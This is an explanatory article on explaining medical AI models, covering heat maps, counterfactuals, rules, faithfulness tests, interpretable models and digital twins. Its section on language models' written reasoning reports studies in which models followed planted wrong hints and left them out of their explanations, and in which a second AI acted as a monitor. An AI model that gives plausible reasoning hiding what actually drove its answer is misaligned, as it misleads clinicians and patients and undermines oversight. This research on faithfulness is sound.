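A chest X-ray consists of pixels rather than named inputs like lactate, so explanations of image classifiers are usually coloured maps laid over the image. The oldest kind uses gradients. For each pixel, software calculates how much the score for "pneumonia" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixel accordingly. Deep-learning software already computes gradients during training, so these maps are easy to make. However, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that they tend to look almost the same whichever label they are meant to explain. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the map for "cat" also highlights the dog.

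A slower alternative, called occlusion, is to cover one patch of the image at a time and see how far the score drops. Grad-CAM gives similar maps much faster. It works on image networks whose layers produce feature maps, which are small grids showing how strongly the network has responded to some learned pattern in each part of the picture. The method takes the last set of these grids and calculates a weight for each one:

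α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).

Here y is the score for the label, A_k(i, j) is the value of grid k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight therefore measures how much, on average, slightly raising a cell in that grid changes the score. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces any negative total with zero.

Suppose a network has two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for "pneumonia". Where the first grid has a value of 4 and the second a value of 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the map shows a warm colour. Where the values are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, which the method sets to zero. A part of the lung that counted against pneumonia therefore looks the same on the map as a part that made no difference.

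The doctor sees a smooth red and yellow cloud over part of the lung, but the smoothness comes from enlarging a coarse grid. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 cells by 14. On an X-ray 40 centimetres across, each cell would be almost 3 centimetres wide, wider than many early tumours. The map also doesn't show what the network responded to in the highlighted area. If the cloud lies over the lower right lung, the network may have responded to fluid, a rib or an inserted tube.

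### Counterfactual explanations and rules

The earlier statement that Maria's glucose forecast would have been 165 with a larger lunch was a counterfactual explanation. Martens and Provost proposed the idea in 2014 to explain why a program had labelled a website as adult content, by listing the words without which it would not have done so. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended it to records made up of numbers. Their method searches for an altered record x′ that is as close as possible to the real record x but gives a chosen output y′. It does this by making

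λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first term penalises missing the target, and the researchers increase λ until the search gets close enough to it. The second term measures how far the altered record is from the real one. It adds up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input typically varies between people. This measure favours changing a few inputs and leaving the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short.

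Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that scored women's risk of diabetes from eight inputs. They looked for changes to each woman's inputs that would have given her a score of about 0.5. One woman would have had that score if her insulin level had been 154.3 two hours into a glucose test. For another, both glucose and insulin had to change.

One prediction can have several counterfactual explanations. Suppose a hospital's software raises an alert when the risk of sepsis is above 30%. For the patient at 40%, normal lactate would have brought the output down to 16%, and normal blood pressure would have brought it to 20%. Either change would have prevented the alert, so a screen with room for only one would leave out the other explanation. The search can also produce impossible records. When Wachter and colleagues first ran theirs on law students' records, it put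 fractions and negative numbers in a field that could only be 0 or 1, and they had to restrict the field to valid values.

A doctor should also be careful about generalising from the change named in a counterfactual. Günther and colleagues show that with a complicated model, changing a value further in the same direction can bring back the original result, so even if an insulin level of 154.3 changes the prediction, a level of 140 may not. They prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour unless the result also holds for a range of values around the altered record or the original one.

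Rules instead list conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever happens to the other inputs. The Anchors method looks for such conditions by holding some inputs fixed, varying the rest and checking that the prediction rarely changes. For the patient at 40%, the rule would be "if lactate is high and pressure is low, then alert", because neither condition alone takes the risk above 30%. With a threshold of 15%, either condition would be enough.

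In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) applied three kinds of explanation to one neural network. They had trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For feature attribution, they used Integrated Gradients, which moves the inputs gradually from a reference patient's values to the real patient's and adds up the gradients along the way.

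| Method | What the clinician saw in the published example |
|---|---|
| Attribution (Integrated Gradients) | The oxygen delivered at 25.8 hours raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average input did |
| Counterfactual (CoMTE) | With a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less delivered oxygen and higher blood pressure, the patient would have dropped out of the top 5% for risk |
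| Rule (Anchors) | If lactate was above 1.4 at 20.4 hours and, at 25.8 hours, delivered oxygen was above 21%, breathing rate above 20 and heart rate above 92, then high risk |

The three explanations overlap heavily but are not interchangeable. Only the attribution ranks the inputs, and the rule includes lactate while the counterfactual does not. The counterfactual method took its replacement values from other patients' records, so each value is realistic, but the combination may not be.

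### Similar past cases

A system can also support a prediction by showing the clinician similar past patients and what happened to them. A screen might show five patients with similar blood pressure and lactate, four of whom developed sepsis. Doctors are used to reasoning from cases, and *Uncertainty-aware explainable AI as a foundational paradigm for digital twins* (2024), an article about manufacturing, describes explanations by example as particularly well suited to how people learn.

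The result depends on what counts as similar. Suppose the current patient has a lactate of 4.0 and a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) of 85. One earlier patient had a lactate of 4.2 and a pressure of 95, and another had 2.0 and 86. Adding up the raw differences gives 10.2 for the first and 3.0 for the second, so the second looks closer despite having half the current patient's lactate. If lactate typically varies by 0.5 between patients and pressure by 10, dividing each difference by the typical variation before adding gives 1.4 and 4.1, which makes the first patient much closer.

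Software can also compare patients by the network's internal numbers. For example, ICare-DT, a digital twin for intensive care, compresses each patient's record into 64 such numbers. The network represents the matched patients similarly, but a doctor may not be able to tell how they are alike. With either kind of comparison, finding that four of five similar patients had sepsis does not show that the network based its prediction on those patients.

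### Explaining a simulation

Engineers can use the same methods on digital twins, sometimes by applying them to a surrogate, a fast model trained to imitate a slow simulation. Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar describe a study of an air traffic simulator in which researchers calculated SHAP values for a surrogate instead of the simulator itself.

Engineers also have an older tool, variance-based sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the spread of a simulation's results. They run the simulation thousands of times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. For input X_i and output Y, they then calculate

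S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

E[Y | X_i] is the average output for a given value of X_i. If this average varies widely as X_i changes, X_i accounts for much of the spread in the output.

Suppose Y = 2X₁ + X₂, where the two inputs are independent and both have variance V. Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so the variance of Y is 4V + V = 5V. For a given X₁, the average output is 2X₁ plus a constant, and this average has variance 4V. X₁'s share of the variance is therefore 4/5, and X₂'s is 1/5. If X₁ is a patient's sensitivity to insulin and X₂ is how fast a meal enters the blood, measuring insulin sensitivity exactly would remove 80% of the variance in the prediction.

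The shares depend on the ranges that the engineers choose. If the variance of X₂ were nine times that of X₁, the shares would be 4/13 and 9/13, so the second input would have the larger share even though the equation is the same. The formula can also miss inputs that act only in combination. If Y = X₁ × X₂ and both inputs average zero, both shares are zero, although nothing else affects Y. Engineers therefore often calculate a second index for each input, the share of variance that would remain if they knew the values of all the other inputs. In this example, it is 1 for both inputs.

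Sensitivity analysis describes a range of possible results, whereas a SHAP value concerns one prediction. Engineers can tailor sensitivity analysis to a particular patient by sampling only values that fit that patient's data. The output is usually a bar chart showing each input's share of the variation in the results, which is more useful for deciding what to measure next than for explaining why the twin gave a certain number.

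A more direct method is to replay the simulation with one input changed. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* describes ReplayBG, a tool that does this for people with diabetes. It fits equations to a period of the person's recorded meals, insulin doses and glucose readings, then runs those equations over the same period with a different dose or meal. In *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity*, researchers replayed one participant's day with either the lunch or its insulin dose at 50% and 150% of the real amount. As expected, a larger lunch or a smaller dose raised glucose, and the differences had almost disappeared after dinner. For another participant, who had exercised for 41 minutes, they simulated sessions of 21, 61 and 81 minutes.

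The output is a pair of curves, one for the real day and one for the altered day, which a patient can understand without knowing statistics. Replays can also be used for conditions that don't involve glucose. *Applications of digital twin technology in cardiometabolic disease management* describes twins of hearts with pacing devices, on which researchers tried different delays between the electrical signals. A replay assumes that everything it leaves unchanged would have stayed the same in real life. However, someone whose glucose dropped after a larger dose might have eaten a snack, which the replay would not include.

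### Counterfactual explanations and counterfactual outcomes

The replayed glucose curve estimates a counterfactual outcome, which is different from a counterfactual explanation. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace the confusion between the two to two research fields that adopted the same word. Both fields use statements of the form "if this had been different, then that would have followed", but one starts from the "if" and the other from the "then".

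| | Counterfactual explanation | Counterfactual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at the start | The prediction to reach | The treatment to compare |
| Worked out | Which inputs would have produced it | What would have happened to the patient |
| Relies on | The model as it stands | Assumptions about cause and effect |
| Check for one patient | Run the model on the altered inputs | None, because the patient had only one treatment |

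In the example from Brown and colleagues, less delivered oxygen would have helped to lower the patient's risk score, according to the counterfactual explanation. This is correct about the network, which had learned from records in which staff gave extra oxygen to patients who were struggling to breathe. But a nurse who turned the oxygen down to lower the score might harm the patient. The explanation does not include an estimate of the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the patient with less oxygen.

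Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats inputs as if each could change independently of the others. They argue that it needs no knowledge of causes because it is meant to show people how a decision depended on their data. They suggest that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model might be more useful to a doctor choosing a treatment, but warn that such models are hard to build.

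A digital twin can produce both kinds of statement. Suppose that Maria's twin forecasts a glucose of 190 and displays "with two more units of insulin, the forecast would have been 150". If the twin is a neural network that has only learned which readings tend to follow which doses, the sentence describes how the network behaves. If the twin's equations represent how insulin acts in the body, and their parameters are right for Maria, the sentence also estimates what the insulin would have done. The wording is the same in both cases, so Maria would need to know how the developers built and tested the twin before she could treat the sentence as advice about her dose.

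## Do the explanations describe what the model really did?

Any of these methods can produce an explanation that is plausible, meaning that it fits what an expert would expect, but not faithful to what the model computed. A heat map centred on a tumour is plausible, but the network might have given the same answer with the tumour blacked out. Nobody can extract the true explanation from a large network for comparison, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, mostly by changing the inputs or the model and checking whether the output or the explanation changes as it should.

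### Removing the inputs that rank highest

If an explanation ranks lactate first, removing the lactate value should change the prediction more than removing any other input. In the earlier sepsis example, SHAP ranked high lactate above low blood pressure. Setting lactate to normal lowers the predicted risk by 24 points, and setting blood pressure to normal lowers it by 20, so the ranking passes the test.

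A deletion test removes patches from an image a few per cent at a time, starting with those the heat map ranks highest, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so its average over the whole test should be low. An insertion test restores the highest-ranked patches to an empty image and checks whether confidence rises quickly. Researchers compare both results with those from removing or restoring patches in random order.

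In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran these tests on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. When they painted the removed patches black, the network's average confidence was 0.347 with Grad-CAM's order and 0.355 with a random order, so the map looked almost worthless. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, so that nothing from them entered the calculation, the averages were 0.336 and 0.512. The likely reason for the difference is that black squares, which don't occur in real scans, disrupt the network's output wherever they are. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, but a faithful explanation should describe a model accurately even when the model performs poorly.

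A poor score can therefore reflect a poor map or a poor test. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports a test on chest X-rays that measured how well the network's prediction recovered when the network received only the highest-ranked parts of the image. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for randomly selected parts, although its maps looked more focused than those of the best-scoring method. The paper recommends caution with the score. But Grad-CAM's convincing maps may also have been unfaithful to the network, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

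### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced another test in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and made the heat map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the new map looks like the original, the original did not depend on what the network had learned. Many popular methods failed. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) extended the test to networks that detect pneumonia on X-rays.

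A larger comparison, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), covered eight methods. Five failed the scrambling test on one set of medical images, and two failed it on another. All eight fell short on at least one of the criteria, which also included whether retraining the model gave similar maps.

Grad-CAM passed the test in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). After the researchers scrambled the last layer of two X-ray networks, the correlations between the old and new maps were 0.03 and −0.13. This shows that the maps depend on the network's training, but not that the highlighted area produced the answer.

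### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often check a heat map against the area a radiologist has marked. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), the best-known benchmark, tested seven heat-map methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and a separate group did the same to show how well people agree. The researchers measured how much each map overlapped with the standard and how often its hottest point fell inside the outline.

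Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 27% worse than the second group's and its hit rate was 29% worse. The gap was widest for small or irregular findings, and for lung lesions the overlap was 76% worse. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

These figures measure plausibility. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the label and score zero against the radiologist's outline, while a map that always highlighted the lungs would score better but be wrong about what the network used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether a poor match was due to the network or the method. For example, the network recognised support devices, such as tubes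 and pacemakers, almost perfectly, but the map's hottest point was on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have used other signs that a patient had a device, or the map may have highlighted the wrong place.

Later studies have found similar gaps. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method made them. Thirty-seven of the maps highlighted the right slice of the scan, but none pointed to the core of the lesion. A review of breast imaging, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026), found that five of 14 studies judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and that none tested the effect on the people reading the images.

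Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a doctor could at least use a map to tell when an answer was wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at another US hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The hottest point of the better network's Grad-CAM map was in the right place for 57.5% of a set of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who tried to locate the same findings. The researchers then calculated how concentrated each map was on the chest, and checked whether correct findings had more concentrated maps than false alarms.

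On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the better network, the maps scored 0.48 at the training hospital and 0.62 in Hanoi, while the network's confidence scored 0.65 and 0.69. In Hanoi, 57% of the network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that to 42%, and keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. A combined warning system, tuned at the training hospital, worked worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them.

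The mathematics helps to explain this result. In the better network, the last step averages the values in each feature grid and adds them up with fixed weights. If M(u, v) is the full Grad-CAM map before negative values become zero, apart from a scaling factor, then

Σ M(u, v) = N × (z − b),

where N is the number of cells in the grid, z is the network's score for the finding and b is a constant. With 100 cells and a score 2 above the constant, the cells add up to 200. The map thus spreads the score out over the image and contains no separate evidence about whether the score is right. A confident false alarm comes from strong signals in the chest, just as a correct finding does. A map can describe this last step exactly and still give a doctor no reason to doubt a wrong answer.

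### Mathematical limits on attribution

Some limits apply however carefully engineers calculate the attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves several for methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their attributions.

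Suppose two models, A and B, use lactate as their only input. For a patient with a lactate of 4, both give a risk of 40%, and both average 10% over all patients. Any complete method must therefore credit lactate with 30 points in each model. But around a level of 4, model A's output rises with lactate and model B's falls. A doctor who sees only the 30 points cannot tell whether a slightly lower lactate would raise or lower the score.

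Two models can also behave identically near a patient but have different attributions. Model C gives the same outputs as model A for lactate levels between 3 and 5, the range that covers all patients similar to this one, but higher outputs elsewhere. Its average output is therefore 35%, and lactate's attribution is 5 points. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any attribution can occur with any behaviour near the patient, so inferring that behaviour from the attribution alone is no better than guessing.

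The proof assumes that the model can take very complicated shapes, which is true of a large network but not of a simple weighted sum. It also doesn't show that any particular hospital's attributions are misleading. An engineer who wants to know the model's output at a lactate of 3.9 can run it with that value. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit that applies even to some very simple functions. When inputs are correlated, as many blood tests are, separate shares for each input cannot represent these functions, but shares for groups of inputs can.

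### When two methods disagree

SHAP and LIME gave slightly different shares in the sepsis example because they define a contribution differently. With real models the differences can be much larger, and a hospital that installs only one method will not see them. Chapagai and colleagues compared how strongly maps from Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME focused on the chest, using two networks. For one network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79) and LIME matched neither closely. For the other, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately and Grad-CAM differed from both.

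In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians react when they do see it. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units across Australia, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Eleven had used computerised decision aids, none of them based on AI, and the other three worked with paper charts. The researchers showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will trigger a hospital's early warning system.

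Each participant saw two real cases in which the prediction had been correct. For each case, the screen listed the three main factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods. In the first case, Method 1 ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm first, and Method 2 did not list it. In the second case, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

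The disagreement did not trouble most participants, as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and weigh it with everything else they knew. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three noted that different evidence often leads to the same clinical decision. But three participants warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and one senior doctor said that information out of context might leave them less certain. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while a clinician is new to a tool, and less once the clinician has come to trust its record.

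Participants judged explanations largely by whether they matched their own thinking. One neonatal doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". This is a judgement of plausibility. The researchers' own standard also tested plausibility, because it was based on which vital sign set off the alarm, a fact about the patient rather than the model. The model made its prediction before the alarm and could have relied on a different sign. If it did, Method 2 might have been more faithful.

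The participants' tolerance makes sense when the alert is right and they will examine the patient anyway. But they never saw a false alarm, so the study cannot show whether a plausible explanation would have led them to accept one. The study was also small, used a desktop prototype and recruited partly through the researchers' contacts.

### The written reasoning of language models

A language model can write its own explanation. It generates text one word or word fragment at a time, each depending on all the text before it. Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The steps can influence the answer because they come before it. But so does the question, and the answer may depend directly on the question and hardly at all on the steps. Companies that sell the leading models usually withhold the full reasoning and show users only a shorter response.

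Researchers test a model's written reasoning by altering either the reasoning or the question. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) describes a test for models that answer questions about medical images. The test changes a detail in the model's reasoning, such as left to right, and checks whether the answer changes to match. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. A third test adds a misleading hint to the question and checks whether the model mentions it.

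*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions. In one question, the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but a model still reasoned about the acute form and answered with the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 73% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

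Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not necessarily wrong. It is more telling that the reasoning rarely reflected the new information. Accuracy also changed by less than two percentage points in 12 of the 14 models when the researchers deleted, shortened or altered steps in the reasoning. They call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer, and note that this is a weaker criticism than saying it misdescribes what does. Eleven of the models were small by current standards, and the researchers had not stored the reasoning of the other three, which were commercial.

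*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models (GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 exam questions. The researchers asked each model to quote the passage behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out those passages one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and the remaining clues may be enough.

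Their experiment with hints is stronger. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two models almost never did. A patient reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen medical arguments for an answer that came from the hint.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used 8,627 questions to compare two kinds of misleading cue: an invented medical claim that supported a wrong option, and a bare assertion that the option was correct. The assertion misled all three models more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented claim and 49% after the assertion.

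On a subset of 1,153 questions, the researchers checked whether the models mentioned the cue. In the two models with readable reasoning, the full reasoning mentioned it in 81% to 98% of cases. The shorter responses that users see often left it out, and GPT-5.4's omitted the assertion 87% of the time. It is disputed whether a text that leaves out a cue is unfaithful or merely incomplete, but the effect is the same for a doctor trying to catch the error. A second AI system, given guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the misled answers when it read one model's full reasoning, and wrongly flagged 5% of the other answers. From the responses alone, it caught at most 32%.

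Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined 40 cases in which one model's full reasoning led to the wrong option without mentioning the cue. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, added the first part to the same question with the cue removed, and let the model finish 30 times. When the cue was an invented claim, about a third of the reasoning was typically enough to make the model choose the wrong answer half the time. When the cue was a bare assertion, this took nearly three quarters of the reasoning. The cue had therefore influenced the reasoning steps, although none of them mentioned it.

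This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that the reasoning hardly matters. A likely explanation is that a model can answer many exam questions without reasoning, so damaging the steps has little effect. Steps that already favour a wrong answer, however, may lead the model to give it. In either case, a fluent medical argument is poor evidence of what caused the answer.

### Finding models that rely on irrelevant cues

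Explanations have been more useful for finding faults in a whole model than for checking single predictions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way. Their X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came mostly from scientific publications and websites, while those of patients without it came from one US hospital. The networks could therefore use any difference between the two sources as a sign of the disease. They did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

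Heat maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, and arrows that someone had added for publication. DeGrave and colleagues tested the maps by swapping the side markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. The marker from the positive image multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and few had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

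The swaps provided evidence for what the maps had only suggested. This approach works well for a cue that occupies its own area of the image, looks out of place to a person, and is easy to move or erase. It works less well for a cue that overlaps with the anatomy. If a network estimates a patient's sex from the shape of the chest and uses that estimate to predict disease, the map may highlight the chest and look normal. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, for example by altering an image too slightly for a viewer to notice.

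Testing at another hospital does not always expose such cues either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, about as reliably at new hospitals as at the original ones. If sicker patients more often have their X-rays taken front to back in both places, a network that relies on the beam's direction will do well in both. To detect this reliance, an auditor has to suspect that cue and compare patients who differ in their disease but had their X-rays taken the same way.

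## Can a health model be built or opened so that its workings can be read?

Explanations added to a finished model can leave a doctor unsure what the model computed. One alternative is to build an interpretable model from the start. Another is to train a large network as usual and then try to read its internal calculations.

### The case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should use interpretable models wherever a wrong decision could do serious harm. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or is a trade secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form, and the best restriction depends on the field. Developers might limit the model to a handful of inputs, because people can keep only about seven things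 in mind at once, or force the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain measurement rises.

Rudin's main argument is that a simple explanation of a black box must be unfaithful to it somewhere, because an explanation that matched it completely could replace the black box. The user does not know where the explanation is wrong. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%. Even when their outputs agree, the explanation and the model may use different inputs. For example, a network might predict deaths from kidney tests without receiving the patient's age, yet a simple rule based on age could match many of its predictions because kidney function declines with age.

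The argument works best against explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do, and less well against narrow statements that an engineer can check. In the earlier sepsis example, "with normal lactate, the output would have been 16%" is exactly true of the model, although it explains little about how the model works in general. Rudin answers that a correct explanation can still omit so much that it is useless for finding faults.

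A readable model also makes it easier to account for facts the model leaves out. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many judges may not know that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A doctor who can see that a sepsis score leaves out last week's surgery can treat the patient as higher-risk. With a black box, the doctor might count the surgery twice or not at all.

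Simple models are also less prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% of forms with five entries.

### Does accuracy suffer on patient records?

Rudin argues that a readable model need not miss more sick patients than a complex one. She calls the common belief that complex models are more accurate a myth for data made up of meaningful measurements, such as age, blood pressure and test results. In a project to predict electrical faults in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from understanding the results, correcting the data and trying again. On records from one Florida county, the criminal risk score COMPAS was no more accurate than three rules based on age, sex and past offences.

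Good short rules are hard to find. Rudin's approach is to search for the model that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Suppose three rules misclassify 12% of patients and a fourth would reduce this to 11.5%. Adding a penalty of 0.01 per rule gives totals of 0.150 and 0.155, so the search keeps three rules. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but Rudin's team used mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them and found the best list for the Florida records in under a minute.

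Doctors use hundreds of scoring systems, in which a patient gets points for certain findings and the total indicates the risk. Doctors designed most of them by hand, but an algorithm can choose the findings and points from data. In 2017, Aaron Struck and colleagues used such an algorithm to build 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients from their brain-wave recordings and history. It has six items, five worth one point and one worth two. A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, while 3 means about 50%. A doctor can add up the points at the bedside and see which finding each point came from.

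An additive model is more flexible because it gives each measurement a curve instead of fixed points:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted risk, b is a constant, and each f is a curve fitted to past records. The curves and the constant make up the whole model, so a doctor can inspect all of it. Each curve shows how the output changes when its measurement changes and the others stay the same. SHAP values for a complex model do not reliably show this.

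The restriction can reduce accuracy when measurements matter in combination. The sepsis model in the earlier example gave a risk of 10% for a typical patient, 20% with high lactate alone, 16% with low blood pressure alone and 40% with both. An additive model that matched the first three figures would give 30% for a patient with both. If the hospital's alert goes off only above 30%, that patient would not trigger it. Developers can fix this by adding a term for the combination of lactate and blood pressure. A doctor can still read a model with a few such terms, but not one with hundreds.

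In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues tested additive models with pairs on the records of pneumonia patients. The models predicted deaths at least as well as random forests, which average the results of many decision trees and are too large to read. In the additive models, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, because hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients at risk. Asthma had its own term, so the researchers could find the problem and correct it, whereas a neural network could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing.

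For records like these, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's claim that complex models often have no advantage over interpretable ones. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be, so that buyers can judge what the complexity adds. But the claim depends on having meaningful inputs, which images and free text do not provide.

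### Concept bottlenecks for images and text

A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has made image models much more accurate. Developers can still make parts of an image model readable, for instance by having it compare the image with stored examples and base its answer on the similarities. These examples determine the prediction, unlike similar cases that software looks up after the prediction is made.

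Another design is the concept bottleneck. A network first estimates a list of named clinical findings from the image, and a simpler model then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. Suppose the network gives 0.9 for consolidation (material filling part of the lung) and 0.4 for fluid around the lung, and the second step calculates

log-odds of pneumonia = −3 + 4 × consolidation + 1 × fluid.

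The result is 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. If a radiologist looks at the X-ray, sees no consolidation and changes the 0.9 to 0, the probability drops to 7%. So the radiologist can correct the model's reasoning as well as reject its answer.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" in 2020, tested the design on knee X-rays. Their network estimated findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then used them to grade the severity of arthritis. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and its error fell when the researchers replaced some of the estimated findings with the correct ones. However, the design needs training images on which experts have marked every chosen finding, and it can lose accuracy if the chosen findings leave out something important.

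The step from pixels to findings also remains opaque. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays. The word refers to the type of machine, which staff often take to patients who are too ill to move. A concept bottleneck has no entry for that word, but information about it can still get through. If the network scores consolidation at 0.72 on portable X-rays and 0.70 on otherwise similar ones, the second step can learn to use the difference. Rounding each finding to yes or no removes most of this information but discards the network's uncertainty.

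Text is harder still, because no readable model can write an answer to a patient's question nearly as well as a large language model. A hospital can instead use the language model for a narrower task, such as extracting from a doctor's notes whether the patient has had seizures, and enter the result into a points score. The doctor can check that entry against the notes and follow how the score is calculated, but can't see how the language model interpreted the notes.

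### A readable network for breast tumours

Pedro Victori, Jasmin Fisher and colleagues at University College London built digital twins of triple-negative breast tumours from written rules. The cells of these tumours lack the three receptors that most breast cancer drugs target. Ralls reports in *Digital twins of cancer patients could help doctors find better treatments* that the researchers read 191 papers and drew a network of 142 genes, proteins and cell processes. They joined these with 379 links, each representing one item switching another on or off. Every item can be off, low or fully on, and two of them serve as the model's output, showing whether the cancer cells die and whether they keep multiplying.

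To make a twin, the researchers entered the mutations and the missing or duplicated genes of one patient's tumour. If the patient's BRCA1 gene was disabled, they fixed its value at zero. They then applied the patient's treatment and ran the rules. In a simplified, invented set of rules, chemotherapy damages DNA, BRCA1 is needed to repair it, and a cell with damaged DNA dies if repair is off. A doctor who doubts the prediction can question any of the rules and look for the research behind it.

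UA.News' *Digital tumour models predicted treatment response in 74% of cases* reports the team's view that doctors can see and verify the program's logic. Doctors can check each link individually, but there are 379, far more than anyone can keep in mind. A doctor would probably need software to pick out the few that mattered for a particular patient.

The researchers first adjusted the network until it reproduced 160 laboratory results from 33 other papers. They then tested it on 31 patients from the completed PARTNER trial, who had received chemotherapy before surgery, with or without the drug olaparib. Ralls reports that the twins' predictions were correct for 23 of them.

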